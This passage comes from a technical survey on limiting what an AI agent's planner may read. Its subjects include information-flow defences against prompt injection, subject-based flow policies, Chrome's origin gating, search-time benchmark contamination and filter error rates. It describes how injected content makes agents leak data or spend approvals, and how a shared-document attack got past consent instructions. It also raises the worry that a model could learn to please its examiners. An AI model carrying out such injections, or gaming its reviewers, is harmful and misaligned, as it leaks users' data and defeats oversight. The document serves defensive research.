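This protection depends on when the sending tool is removed. If the plan reads the email, then the account number, and only then removes the tool, an injected call can go out first. Removing the tool between the two reads is also too late if the agent still holds private data from an earlier session. Removing it also means that an assistant can't send a reply after reading an email. The definition doesn't count this as a failure, so even a system that blocks every call qualifies as relatively secure.

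Dongol also examines user approval. If the user approves the next use of the email tool, an injected message can use up that approval before the real reply goes out. Approving the exact message prevents this, but an attacker who can time the reply may still learn a little, because an injected copy of the approved message would arrive slightly early.

The fence theorem has a narrower reach than its simple rule suggests:

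- A trusted planner must write the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. The theorem does not apply to an ordinary agent whose model chooses every call as it goes.
- Each injection may cause only one call, and the moments at which the model obeys must not depend on a secret or on whether an earlier call was blocked.
- Tool calls may not return outside content that depends on the query. This excludes the chemistry assistant's literature search.
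- The attacker sees the contents and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing or the calls that the program refused.
- The theorem covers leaks only. An injection that makes the agent delete a file without revealing anything is outside it.

Dongol used AI tools to help generate the proofs, and a proof checker verified them. The checker can confirm that the theorems follow from the definitions, but not that a real agent meets the conditions.

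### Use in products

Some designs are easier to move from research into products than others. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* classifies Progent as a control that developers can place around an existing agent. CaMeL requires them to rewrite the agent, and FIDES requires them to adopt a new planner.

Microsoft's experimental release of FIDES in Agent Framework reduces that work. Developers who already build agents with the library can turn FIDES on, but they still have to label their tools and write policies. The benchmark results may not carry over, because the tests used labels drawn from the attacks themselves and instructions the researchers had tuned by hand on the office tasks.

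## Can "only domain-relevant information" be written as a flow policy?

The injection rule is meant to stop untrusted text, such as a stranger's email, from causing the system to spend the user's money. The purpose of the domain rule is less obvious, because reading a plant's location does no harm to a chemist. People who have proposed rules of this kind were mostly worried about what a very capable AI system might do with knowledge from outside its field.

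### Reasons to confine a system to one field

AI safety researchers use the name STEM AI for a system trained only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. It would have little reason to model people, so it should be worse at deceiving them. Its developers would also examine its internal workings to make sure it was not reasoning about anything else. It might still work out how proteins fold, but it would be no use for the many jobs that involve people. It might also build a second system that did not stay within the same limits.

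In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant give several reasons for avoiding models of people in AI systems. One is that such models make a system's work harder to check. Suppose a system designs a city's transit network, and people examine the design before building it. If the system knows nothing about people, a design that looks good to the examiners probably is good. If it does model people, it may have learned what examiners approve of, so a design could look good to them without being good. They also worry about bugs, because a faulty system that understands people can predict which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will overlook.

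They admit that this ignorance is hard to achieve. A transit network is for people, so it is hard to specify one without describing them, and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever set it. A system that has to satisfy human overseers will also tend to learn about them, so keeping it ignorant of people could mean giving up some oversight, which would make it less safe.

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) proposed controlling a system's knowledge from the start. An advanced AI system would first produce the most compact program that could still learn any subject. A program that small should contain very few facts about the world. Engineers would then teach each copy one specialty from material they had audited, which Drexler called knowledge metering. Each task could start from a saved copy, so that a specialist would not retain information from earlier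 tasks. In his engineering example, one program interacts with the user, a second turns the request into a formal, essentially physical description, and the programs that produce designs work from that description.

Drexler expected metering to work well for facts that nobody could deduce. No system, however intelligent, can guess Chinese vocabulary without seeing any. He was less confident about samples of everyday knowledge, because it's very hard to judge how much a system could infer from them.

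A rule about the context can't undo what a model learned in training. The models that run today's agents were trained on a large part of the web, so they contain information about suppliers, plants and people before they make their first tool call. Kumar and Garrabrant expected systems trained on human text and video to learn to model people, and suggested training in artificial environments as an alternative.

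### Supplying the facts that training left out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep one subject, biology that could be misused, out of models by filtering their training data. They trained the models, which had 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch. Their stronger filter dropped any document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models scored no better than chance on one type of test of the missing subject, and did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the kind of text the filter had removed.

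But the filtered models could use the missing facts when given them. The researchers had another model write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts, and the filtered models answered well with the abstract in their context. The questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract, so the test does not show that a filtered model could carry out a long project in an unfamiliar field. But a planner that had never heard of a particular plant could still learn its location from a search result.

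Circuit breaking, extra training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, stopped the models from using the abstracts. It failed when the researchers also retrained the models on the missing subject. That attack is a greater risk for models that anyone can download than for models that an operator keeps on its own servers.

Filtering the training data and controlling the context therefore complement each other. A model trained on filtered data can look up what it lacks if it has an open search tool, and an ordinary model may already know what a filter removes from its context. O'Brien and colleagues point out that letting a filtered model look things up can be useful, since a provider could leave dual-use biology out of the training data and connect a database of it only for trusted users.

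Filtering research also suggests labelling short passages rather than whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which tries to remove medicine from a model while keeping biology, reports that models can learn a subject from short runs of words inside longer documents. Removing every document that contains such a passage would also discard a lot of harmless text. *DETER* (2026) adds training that pushes the model away from medical text. In a model with 113 million parameters, this made the missing knowledge harder to restore, and it worked best together with filtering. The largest model in those tests had about a billion parameters, so the results may not hold for models that can run an agent.

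### The rule in symbols

To write the domain rule as a flow policy, let K be a list of subjects. Drexler printed a table that could serve, with 43 academic disciplines taken from Wikipedia. Chemistry is among the natural sciences, geography among the social sciences and business among the professions. The label λ(v) of a piece of data v is the set of subjects in K that v gives information about. Combined data takes the union of the labels:

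λ(a combined with b) = λ(a) ∪ λ(b).

The operator chooses an allowed set A, which is part of K. If the context holds messages m₁ to mₙ, the domain rule is

λ(m₁) ∪ … ∪ λ(mₙ) ⊆ A.

For the catalyst chemist's assistant, A might contain only chemistry.

Existing designs can support labels like these. Costa and colleagues describe a label that lists everyone who could have written a text, and such labels also combine by union. If Ana and Ben can edit one document, and Ben and Chloe can edit another, the label on a text that combines the two documents lists all three people. The tracking method requires only that the labels form a lattice, which sets ordered by inclusion do. Garby and colleagues use such sets in their examples, with "untrusted" and "secret" as the possible members.

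A union lies inside A exactly when each of its parts does, so the program can check each new message separately. The model's reply takes the combined label of everything in the context, which is already inside A, so the reply can always go back into the context. The order for nickel chloride was blocked because one forum post made all later messages untrusted. That can't happen here because the program never admits a message whose label is outside A.

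FIDES's hiding step then needs a fixed limit, A, in place of the context's current label. The program hides v if

λ(v) ⊈ A.

This change alone keeps the context within the rule, as long as the labels are correct and the starting messages comply. Each later step adds either a field whose label is inside A or a variable name, which FIDES treats as harmless.

Costa and colleagues give the developer's and user's messages the lowest label by default. In a lattice of subjects, that label is the empty set, which means the text is about no subject and may go anywhere. If the chemist writes that the plant in Ghent has run out of palladium, that label is wrong. Garby and colleagues likewise give the lowest label to any unlabelled value. A safe default for the domain rule would be K itself, which hides text until it is labelled.

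FIDES's tools for looking inside variables also need new limits. The inspect tool would have to reject any variable whose label is not inside A. The exception for Booleans would have to be removed too, because even a one-bit answer keeps the label of its subject.

### One paper, field by field

Suppose the literature search returns the nickel paper as a record with eight fields, and A contains only chemistry. The table compares the subject test with FIDES's usual trust test in a context that is still trusted.

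| Field | Subjects | Trust test | Subject test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record number | None | Show | Show |
| Publication date | Library studies | Show | Hide |
| Title | Chemistry | Hide | Show |
| Preparation method | Chemistry | Hide | Show |
| Temperature and yield | Chemistry | Hide | Show |
| Authors' employer | Business | Hide | Hide |
| Plant location | Geography | Hide | Hide |
| Remark that cobalt in one supplier's nickel salt lowered the yield | Chemistry, business | Hide | Hide |

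The trust test hides everything the authors wrote, while the subject test shows their chemistry but hides the date, even though the date came from the database. An operator who wanted both protections could pair the labels and hide whatever failed either test, but the planner would then see only the record number. The operator could instead show the planner untrusted chemistry and block consequential calls afterwards, which would suit an assistant that only gives advice but not one that also orders supplies.

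The remark about cobalt could be the most useful sentence in the paper, but the program hides it because a text on two subjects needs permission for both. The model could see the chemistry only if something separated the effect of cobalt from the supplier's name and labeled each part.

The program also needs a label on each field. In FIDES, a label on a record applies to everything inside it, so if the search tool labelled the whole paper with all its subjects, the program would hide all of it. Most papers arrive as running text that mixes chemistry and commerce within paragraphs. A quarantined model could extract the preparation method, but FIDES would give the extract the combined label of everything the model had read, including business and geography, so the planner could not read it.

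A trusted step therefore has to lower the label, which is a form of declassification. In designs against injection, such exceptions are supposed to be rare. Under the domain rule, most of the chemistry from ordinary papers would need such an exception to reach the planner. The lattice can stop data with the wrong subjects, but it can't produce the clean extract the planner needs.

The planner can still use data that it is not allowed to read. For example, it could pass the supplier's name to the ordering tool as a variable. FIDES labels a tool's result with the combined labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data that the tool reads, so the order confirmation would be hidden too. If the planner ran a simulation with a hidden value, it could not read the result, even if the result contained only chemistry.

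FIDES labels whatever a tool writes in the same way. If the assistant saves the plant's location in a laboratory notebook, the notebook gets the geography label, and the program hides its contents when the planner next opens it. This prevents the planner from bypassing the rule by saving the location and reading it back, but if the program treats the notebook as one item, a single stray fact makes all the notes unreadable to the planner.

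### Checking before the model reads

The domain rule needs the stricter version of FIDES's policy check, in which the program checks queries to the model as well as tool calls. It would allow a query with conversation history h only if

λ(h) ⊆ A.

In Costa and colleagues' algorithm, a failed check ends the run, so the hiding step should filter search results, rather than the check before the query. That check then catches programming mistakes, such as a tool result that reached the history without passing through the hiding step.

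The check can't catch a wrong label because it reads the same labels as the hiding step. *DETER* has a similar problem. The classifier that chose its training data also split one of its test sets, so the tests may miss the classifier's errors.

The operator must decide separately which subjects the quarantined model may read. FIDES calls this model as a tool, so the tool's policy can specify a different allowed set from the planner's. If that set includes every subject, one model in the system reads everything, but if it is as narrow as the planner's, the quarantined model can't help separate chemistry from commerce in a mixed text.

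### The planner as the outsider

Costa and colleagues assume that the model is trusted. Their attacker can tamper with the data that tools fetch and can watch the effects of some tool calls, but never sees the model's inputs or outputs. Under the domain rule, by contrast, the program withholds information from the planner itself. The planner sees everything in its context, including error messages and the number of results. It also writes the next query, so it can search for what the program has withheld. It might do this without bad intent, for example if the chemist asks where to send a sample.

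The plant's location is also an unusual thing to protect because it is public, whereas ordinary secrecy protects information that outsiders don't know, such as the laboratory's stock list. The location may appear in another paper, or the model may have learned it during training.

Suppose two versions of the nickel paper differ only in the plant's location, and the planner sees exactly the same context with either version. The system then satisfies noninterference for that fact, even if the planner learned the true location in training. A proof of noninterference would therefore show that the program passed the planner no information about the location, but not whether the planner had already learned it.

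How much a mistake matters depends on why the operator wanted the rule. A single injected payment can be a disaster, but a stray place name probably isn't, so an operator who only wants to keep a specialist focused could accept some errors. Kumar and Garrabrant are stricter about models of people. To the extent that such models are a bad idea, they think it best to have none at all, and they recommend making that choice early in a system's design, so a filter that usually works would not satisfy them.

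### Need-to-know categories

Armies and intelligence services have long used rules of this form. In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula modeled these rules mathematically for the US Air Force. In their model, every document has a level, such as secret, and a set of categories, such as nuclear or NATO. People may read a document only if their clearance is at least as high as its level and includes all of its categories. The categories express need-to-know, so a high rank does not entitle an officer to read about a project he does not work on.

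If every document has the same level, the condition becomes

λ(document) ⊆ categories in the reader's clearance.

This is the domain rule, with the planner as the reader and A as its clearance. Denning's example of medical, financial and criminal records works the same way. So flow policies based on subject matter are not new, and officials have always had to consider what a document contains when they choose its categories.

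Bell and LaPadula's "no write down" rule also forbade programs from copying information into places with weaker labels. FIDES's labels on stored data serve the same purpose in the notebook example. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) proves a property of this kind for FlowSeal, a system that stops personal assistants from disclosing private records.

Need-to-know can accommodate different tasks by changing the allowed set A while the labels stay the same. For a question about yields, A could contain only chemistry. For a question about impurities from different suppliers, the operator could add business so that the planner could read the remark about cobalt. Someone other than the planner must choose A, or the planner could widen its own clearance.

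The comparison works less well for the documents. An army can require its staff to mark the reports they write, but the nickel paper carries no such marks, and neither does the rest of the web. An army also protects a limited body of secrets, while the domain rule withholds every subject the operator has not allowed.

### Source, subject and relevance

Garby and colleagues explain why designers of secure agents moved away from judging content. If a program inspects text for attacks, attackers can look for wording it doesn't recognise. Labelling text by its source avoids this problem, since an attacker can rewrite a web page but can't make it come from the user. The domain rule requires judging content again, so whoever writes a text also influences its subject label. They can also include a location in a reaction condition by writing "at ambient pressure in Ghent".

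Shim and colleagues show that a rule can fail when the agent's own model decides whether it applies. They attacked an assistant instructed to follow a strict consent procedure whenever someone requested private information. In one attack, an outsider shared a document and invited the assistant to fill in its section. The assistant treated this as ordinary collaboration, so it never started the procedure. Three attacks of this general kind obtained between 44% and 76% of the private items, compared with 2% to 3% for the attacks the instructions were designed to resist.

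FlowSeal takes that decision away from the assistant. It labels private records by owner, and its program checks every attempt to write or share something. In the tests, leaks ranged from 0% to 3.3%. Usefulness on harmless tasks was 72.4%, against 75.9% for the best of the other defences. The tests mostly left out prompt injection, which Shim and colleagues expected other tools to handle.

A domain filter should copy this arrangement and check every message before the planner reads it. FlowSeal's method of judging content would be harder to copy. It uses a language model outside the assistant's conversation to compare a proposed output with particular records and decide whether the output gives away private information. A chemistry filter has no such records to compare against, so it has to recognise anything that isn't chemistry.

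Even perfect subject labels would not capture relevance. A policy that compares each text's label with A has two fixed properties:

- If it allows two texts separately, it also allows them together.
- If it allows a collection of texts, it also allows any part of the collection.

Relevance has neither property. A remark about the minerals in a reaction's cooling water and another about the air pressure might each be harmless chemistry but together identify the plant's site. A supplier's name might be relevant only alongside a measurement of cobalt. The program cannot treat these cases correctly, however the separate texts are labeled.

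The need-to-know answer is therefore right that a flow policy can restrict the context by subject, but the objection is right that this doesn't ensure relevance. An operator can require every text in the context to have a label from an approved list. That is weaker than requiring every text to be relevant to the chemist's question, though it may be close enough for many jobs. Costa and colleagues note that a policy can also examine the whole labelled history of a conversation, so a program could refuse the second remark about the plant's surroundings after admitting the first, but the operator would have to anticipate that combination.

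## Who decides whether a tool result is relevant, and how often are they wrong?

A flow policy only compares labels, so a person, program or model (the labeller) has to assign them first. For the domain rule, the labeller has to decide whether each text is about an allowed subject, and it can judge by the text's source, the part of a record the text fills, or the content itself. Researchers have measured errors in all three methods, mostly in systems with other purposes.

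### Three labellers for the nickel paper

Suppose the operator of the catalyst chemist's assistant tries each method in turn. The source labeller admits everything from approved chemistry journals and nothing else. The field labeller works on papers that another program has split into parts. It keeps the preparation method, the temperature and the yield, and drops the rest, including the authors' affiliation. The content labeller is a classifier or a second language model that reads every passage and admits the ones about chemistry.

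| Text | By source | By field | By content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature and yield | Admits | Admits | Admits |
| Plant location, in the authors' affiliation | Admits | Removes | Removes |
| Supplier's name, inside the preparation method | Admits | Admits | May admit, since the passage is mostly chemistry |
| Remark that cobalt in one supplier's salt lowered the yield | Admits | Removes | Could go either way |
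| A chemist's forum post about drying solvents | Removes | Removes, unless it has the same fields | Admits |

The source labeller takes little compute, and clever wording can't change its labels. But it lets in the plant's location along with the yields, and it rejects sound chemistry from theses, patents and forums.

The field labeller finds the location where papers normally give it but misses it in the middle of the method. It also drops anything the person who wrote the list did not foresee, such as the effect of cobalt.

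Only the content labeller could find a place name inside a method or keep the remark about cobalt. To do so, it has to read text that outsiders wrote, and how it labels a mixed sentence depends on its training or prompt. An operator can require text to pass all three, but then loses every useful passage that any one of them rejects.

### Approved websites in Chrome

Google has designed a source labeller for its Chrome browser. In January 2026 it launched auto browse, an assistant that opens and clicks through websites for the user (Bloomberg, *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026). *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) had described the assistant's safeguards, including Agent Origin Sets, the month before.

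Browsers have long stopped one origin (roughly, one website, identified by its address) from reading another's data, but an agent that works across several sites for a user can undo that separation. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026), a post on a company blog, reports that University of Washington researchers found this weakness in four of seven agentic browsers.

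Under Google's design, the planner proposes origins for a task, and a gating function decides which of them are relevant. Chrome keeps the approved origins in two sets. The model may read content from read-only origins, and it may also click and type on read-writable origins. Many web pages contain frames that load from other sites, such as advertisements. If a frame's origin is in neither set, Chrome does not send the frame's content to the model.

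When the planner wants to visit a new site, a separate model checks the site's relevance before Chrome opens it. A fixed rule also restricts model-written web addresses to known public ones, because a made-up address could carry private data out.

The gating function never reads untrusted web content, so a hostile page can't cause it to approve another site. This also means the gate can't check what is on the pages it approves. If the chemist asked Chrome to look up the nickel paper, the gate would presumably approve the journal's website. Chrome would hide the advertisements, but the model would read the plant's location along with the yields. The gate could also remove useful content. If a journal loaded its data tables in a frame from another company's site, and the gate classified that site as irrelevant, the model wouldn't receive the tables.

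For tools other than web pages, Chrome checks whether the call suits the task. A literature search suits a chemistry task regardless of what it returns.

The first version of Origin Sets was simpler than the design. Parker writes that it tracked only the read-writable set, so it is unclear how much of the limit on reading was in force. Berschadski's *Future Mode Part 2* (August 2026) still described Chrome as limiting the agent to origins relevant to its immediate task, but did not say whether Google had added the read-only set. Google calls the agent an experimental feature in its help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. Kanchwala (2026), in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*, reports that Google has since offered it to paying subscribers in India.

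Neither Parker nor Berschadski gives an error rate for the gate. Google may be able to measure one. Its *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a test environment with thousands of simulated websites for auto browse, where engineers could decide beforehand which sites each task needs. Parker expected to adjust the gate after seeing how it interfered with people's real tasks.

### Blocked sites and benchmark answers

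Tests of search agents provide better measurements of source labels. Many benchmarks are on the web with their answers. If an agent finds the answers during a test, its score no longer shows how well it reasons. The tester therefore wants to keep the answers out of the agent's context and let in the rest of the web, which is the reverse of the domain rule.

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three search agents from Perplexity on three benchmarks. They recorded the address of every page the agents retrieved and looked for copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face, which hosts datasets as well as models. The agents retrieved such a copy for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. The figure was about 1% for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and between 2% and 4% for GPQA, a set of graduate-level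 science questions.

When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and repeated the affected questions, accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Scores on the full benchmarks fell much less, and on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA they stayed far above the agents' scores without search. Most of the gain from search may come from legitimate research, but the researchers suspect that papers, blogs and other copies leak answers too. Their check could not show whether they do, because it recognised only Hugging Face addresses that contained a benchmark's name.

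Restricting access at the source had not worked either. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA were behind access controls on Hugging Face, but other users had uploaded open copies. Some of those users had also removed the marker text that benchmark makers add so developers can recognise the data and exclude it from training.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked at the pages as well as their addresses. They ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open search agent, on six sets of medical questions. First they flagged addresses that matched a list of dataset hosts, exam websites and benchmark names. Then they measured how much of each question's wording appeared on the pages the agent visited, and had a language model judge whether a page gave away the answer. Their counts work out as follows:

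| Benchmark | Questions | Search returned a flagged address | Agent read the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74% | 24% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 30% | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 32% | 3.0% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 32% | 2.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical subset | 149 | 48% | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 41% | 0.9% |

Flagged addresses rarely led the agent to a leaked answer. On MedXpertQA, they came up for 994 questions, and the agent found the answer for only 23 of them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their list misses some sites, so the real leak rates may be higher. Finding a leaked answer had a large effect. On MedMCQA, the agent's current answer was right 19% of the time when it reached a page with the solution and 79% of the time one step later.

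The researchers then ran three commercial agents on the first 100 MedQA questions, matched the questions against the pages each agent had visited, and checked the matches by hand. Gemini Deep Research had visited a page with both the question and the answer for 60 of the 100 questions, Step Deep Research for 9, and Valyu for none, perhaps because Valyu appears to search restricted sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers, instead of the general web.

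The approved list of sources kept out everything it should for one set of questions, but when the researchers gave Valyu questions from PubMedQA, a benchmark compiled from PubMed's own abstracts, the leak rate was 78%. A chemistry operator who approves a journal faces the same problem, because whether the journal's papers reveal too much besides chemistry depends on what the operator wants to withhold.

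A high leak rate doesn't always change the score much. Gemini Deep Research answered 97% of the MedQA questions correctly without web search and 99% with it, so the 60 leaks could have raised its score by only about two points.

### Pages from before a certain date

A date should be the easiest label to apply, because nobody has to judge what a text is about. Researchers rely on dates when they test how well language models forecast. They take a question whose outcome is already known, limit the web search to pages from before the question opened, and ask the model for a probability.

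In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether search engines' date filters keep out information from after the cutoff date. They took 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and had a language model write 10 to 20 searches for each. They collected about 100 pages per question through Google's date filter, and did the same with DuckDuckGo's for 389 of the questions. Another model, given the correct outcome, scored each page from 0 to 4 by how much later information it revealed.

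| At least one page contained | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Later information on the topic | 98.5% of questions | 98.2% |
| At least a weak hint about the outcome | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Major evidence about the outcome | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| The outcome itself | 41.0% | 54.8% |

About a third of all pages contained something from after the cutoff. The share was over 46% for questions that opened in 2021 or 2022 and about 27% for those from 2025, presumably because older pages have had more time to change.

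El Lahib and colleagues traced the leaks to several causes, and each has a counterpart in the chemist's case:

- Somebody had updated the page. The filter returned a database of missile tests that dated from 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. An operator who approves a web page for the chemist has the same problem if the page changes later.
- The page contained parts from different times. An article from 2016 was clean, but a box of related stories beside it reported a missile launch in December 2023, which answered the question. The plant's location sits in a chemistry paper in much the same way.
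- The label was wrong. One page gave 2020 as its last update and mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A program that checked the stated date a second time would have passed it again.

The researchers also count pages where the lack of any mention of an event suggests that it never happened. These cases involve inference, not errors in the filter's labels.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) had already reported individual cases of this kind, including an article dated January 2024 that contained news of that October's Nobel Peace Prize. It also suggests that the search ranking of old pages reflects later events. A search for "October 7" limited to the years before 2022 returned mostly articles about conflict in the Middle East, although the date became famous only in 2023.

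El Lahib and colleagues measured how the leaks affected forecasts on 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page containing the outcome. They scored the forecasts by the average squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.108 with pages that contained major evidence or the outcome itself, 0.242 with only clean pages, and 0.244 with no pages. On these questions, nearly all the apparent benefit of searching came from pages that the filter should have removed.

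This effect came from the few pages the model saw that gave the outcome, an average of 2.6 per question out of roughly 100 that the search had collected. The 93 questions were chosen because their outcomes had leaked, so the effect over all questions would be smaller. The same model judged the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages in the same way both times.

The researchers recommend replacing live search with copies of web pages saved before the cutoff. A saved copy can't change after the operator approves it, but it would still contain whatever appeared beside the article when the page was saved.

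### Choosing fields for each task

An older design comes closer to a relevance filter, because it decides piece by piece what a model may read. Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, built an assistant that deals with outsiders on a user's behalf, for example to book a table or answer a recruiter's questions. The user's data consists of 26 labelled fields, such as name, allergies and religious beliefs. An ordinary assistant has all 26 in its context and has to decide what to reveal while an outsider is asking for more. AirGapAgent divides the work between two models:

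1. The user states the task.
2. The first model, called the minimizer, goes through the fields and decides which of them the task requires. It never sees any message from the outsider.
3. The second model talks to the outsider and has only the chosen fields in its context.
4. If the outsider asks for something else, the assistant can ask the user to release it.

The researchers tested the design with 20 invented people and eight tasks. Their attack adds a made-up circumstance, such as an emergency, to a question to make disclosure seem appropriate. The table gives results for an easier selection of fields and tasks, first for the ordinary assistant and then for AirGapAgent.

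| Model | Relevant data shared, no attack | Irrelevant data withheld, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 98.9% → 88.7% | 45.2% → 96.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 74.1% → 65.5% | 37.6% → 92.0% |
| GPT-4 | 79.6% → 78.9% | 31.4% → 86.8% |
| Mistral Large | 87.1% → 83.2% | 34.8% → 90.9% |

The models are old, but the reason for the improvement does not depend on them. The second model can't reveal what is not in its context, however persuasive the outsider is. With Gemini Ultra, this protection also withheld about a tenth of the data that the tasks needed.

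In an experiment directly relevant to the domain rule, Bagdasarian and colleagues replaced the minimizer's usual task description, such as answering a pharmacist's questions about a flu vaccine, with only the general domain, such as health care. The share of irrelevant data that the minimizer held back fell from 89.6% to 56.9%. For film recommendations it fell from 94% to 35%, while for a doctor's appointment it stayed at 100%.

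Some of that fall isn't error, because a fact can be relevant to health care in general but not to one vaccination, and the researchers scored the answers against the specific task. But an operator who tells a labeller to admit "chemistry" has also named a general field instead of a specific task. If the operator cares about relevance to the chemist's question, the labeller should see the question too.

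The minimizer's error rate varied by field. In the full test with Gemini Ultra, when the task didn't need these details, it always held back social security numbers and religious beliefs, and held back favourite foods and hobbies at least 95% of the time. But it held back the user's name only 63% of the time, age 50% and hours of exercise 40%. A filter for the nickel paper could likewise have a low average error rate and still regularly let through one kind of irrelevant fact, so an operator would need a separate error rate for each kind.

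Gemini Ultra wrote the answer key, and the researchers inspected it by hand. The key counts holiday preferences as relevant to a job interview, on the grounds that an employer needs to plan shifts, which a person might dispute. The model was consistent, however. When the researchers generated all 208 judgements 25 times, only one ever changed. Gemini Ultra also got the best results as a minimizer, which the researchers say is unsurprising because it had written the answer key.

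AirGapAgent had two advantages that a chemistry filter would lack. The user's data was already divided into fields, whereas most papers are running text. The minimizer also read only the user's own request and data, which the researchers assume are trustworthy, while a filter on search results has to read whatever the search returns.

### Classifiers that read every passage

Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* explains that classifiers scan search results, web pages, emails and files for hidden injections before that content reaches Gemini's planner. A domain filter would also have to run before the planner reads the content. In Chrome, according to Parker, the injection classifier runs alongside the planner and blocks actions based on content it has flagged. This is enough to stop a payment, but too late to stop the planner from reading a place name.

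Google accepts that no detector catches every injection, so it adds fixed rules about which addresses Gemini may open or send data to. A domain filter has no such backup, since the planner reads whatever the filter admits.

Research on leaked answers gives some idea of how accurately a model judges passages. Wang and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators on Medbullets questions. The judge found 83.3% of the cases in which a page gave away the answer, and raised no false alarms. It flagged only ten search steps on that benchmark, so the figure is rough. El Lahib and colleagues had people score 134 pages, and their judge gave the same score for 76% of them. Most disagreements were between neighbouring scores. For pages that revealed the outcome outright, the judge scored 0.82 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect.

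Both judges had the correct answer and only had to check whether the page contained it. A chemistry filter has to recognise any subject that isn't chemistry, which seems harder. But both judges were general models working from a prompt, and a classifier trained on thousands of labelled chemistry passages might do better than either.

### Two percent of 8,000 passages

Suppose such a classifier is much better than those judges, and makes mistakes only 2% of the time. Over a few months the chemist's searches return 8,000 passages, of which 400 are outside the domain. The filter wrongly admits

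0.02 × 400 = 8 passages

and wrongly removes

0.02 × 7,600 = 152 passages of good chemistry.

The filter correctly removes the other 392 irrelevant passages, so more than a quarter of the 544 passages it discards are useful. These useful passages are unlikely to be a random selection. A chemistry classifier would score a sentence like the remark about cobalt as doubtful, so the filter may remove unusual findings more often than routine ones.

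If the filter's errors are independent of one another, the chance that it stops all 400 irrelevant passages is

(1 − 0.02)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03%. The table gives the same calculation for other miss rates, starting with the one that Wang and colleagues measured.

| Irrelevant passages missed | Expected number admitted | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 67 | Practically zero |
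| 2% | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1% | 4 | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 0.01% | 0.04 | 96% |

Eight stray passages among nearly 7,500 are acceptable if an operator wants to keep a specialist focused. If the operator wants none, the filter can miss only about one irrelevant passage in 10,000, and the operator would have trouble proving that any filter is that good.

Errors usually aren't independent. If the 400 passages were all copies of one notice about the plant, the filter would have a 98% chance of admitting none and a 2% chance of admitting all of them. The expected number admitted would still be eight, the same as with independent errors. Real collections lie between these two extremes, because papers from one publisher tend to present the same facts in the same way.

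The same uncertainty applies to adding a second filter. Two independent filters that each miss 2% would together miss 0.04%, which raises the chance of missing nothing to 85%. They would also remove about 300 good passages instead of 152. But two language models trained on similar text will probably miss the same sentences, and then the second filter removes more good chemistry passages without stopping many more leaks. A source list and a classifier are a better pair because they use different evidence. Han and colleagues likewise recommend several different filters for search agents, on the assumption that each misses different things.

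The error rate may also change once the filter is in use. A rate measured on ordinary papers doesn't apply to text that somebody wrote to get past the filter. The proportion of irrelevant text can change too. If the chemist starts asking where to send samples, the planner will search for addresses, and far more than 400 of the next 8,000 passages will be outside the domain.

An operator can check the filter by having people read some of its decisions, but reading only the flagged pages won't reveal what the filter missed. For MedQA, Wang and colleagues had people check only the pages that the judge had flagged. They could tell that about 95% of the flags were correct, but not how many leaks the judge had missed. To find misses, somebody has to read what the filter admitted, where misses are rare. In the chemist's case, the filter admits 7,456 passages, eight of them by mistake. A person who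 reads 300 of these at random has a 72% chance of finding no mistakes, and would have to read about 2,300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

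## What can a model learn even when every label is right?

Even if the filter in the catalyst chemist's assistant never made a mistake and the planner read only chemistry, the planner could still learn where the nickel paper's team has its plant, or who sold the team its nickel salt. It might infer the answer from the chemistry it reads, piece it together from many yes-or-no answers, or pick it up from the program's behaviour, such as how many results a search returns or whether a call fails.

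### Guesses from visible fields

Planners made inferences of this kind when Costa and colleagues tested FIDES and a simpler, related planner that can't look inside variables. The simpler planner assumed that a payment dated 1 January was a New Year's gift, although it couldn't read the payment's description. FIDES judged a bank payment suspicious from its size alone. In some travel tasks, the simpler planner recommended the correct highly rated hotel although the program had hidden the ratings and reviews. Some of those recommendations may have been lucky guesses, since the planner was choosing from a given set of hotels.

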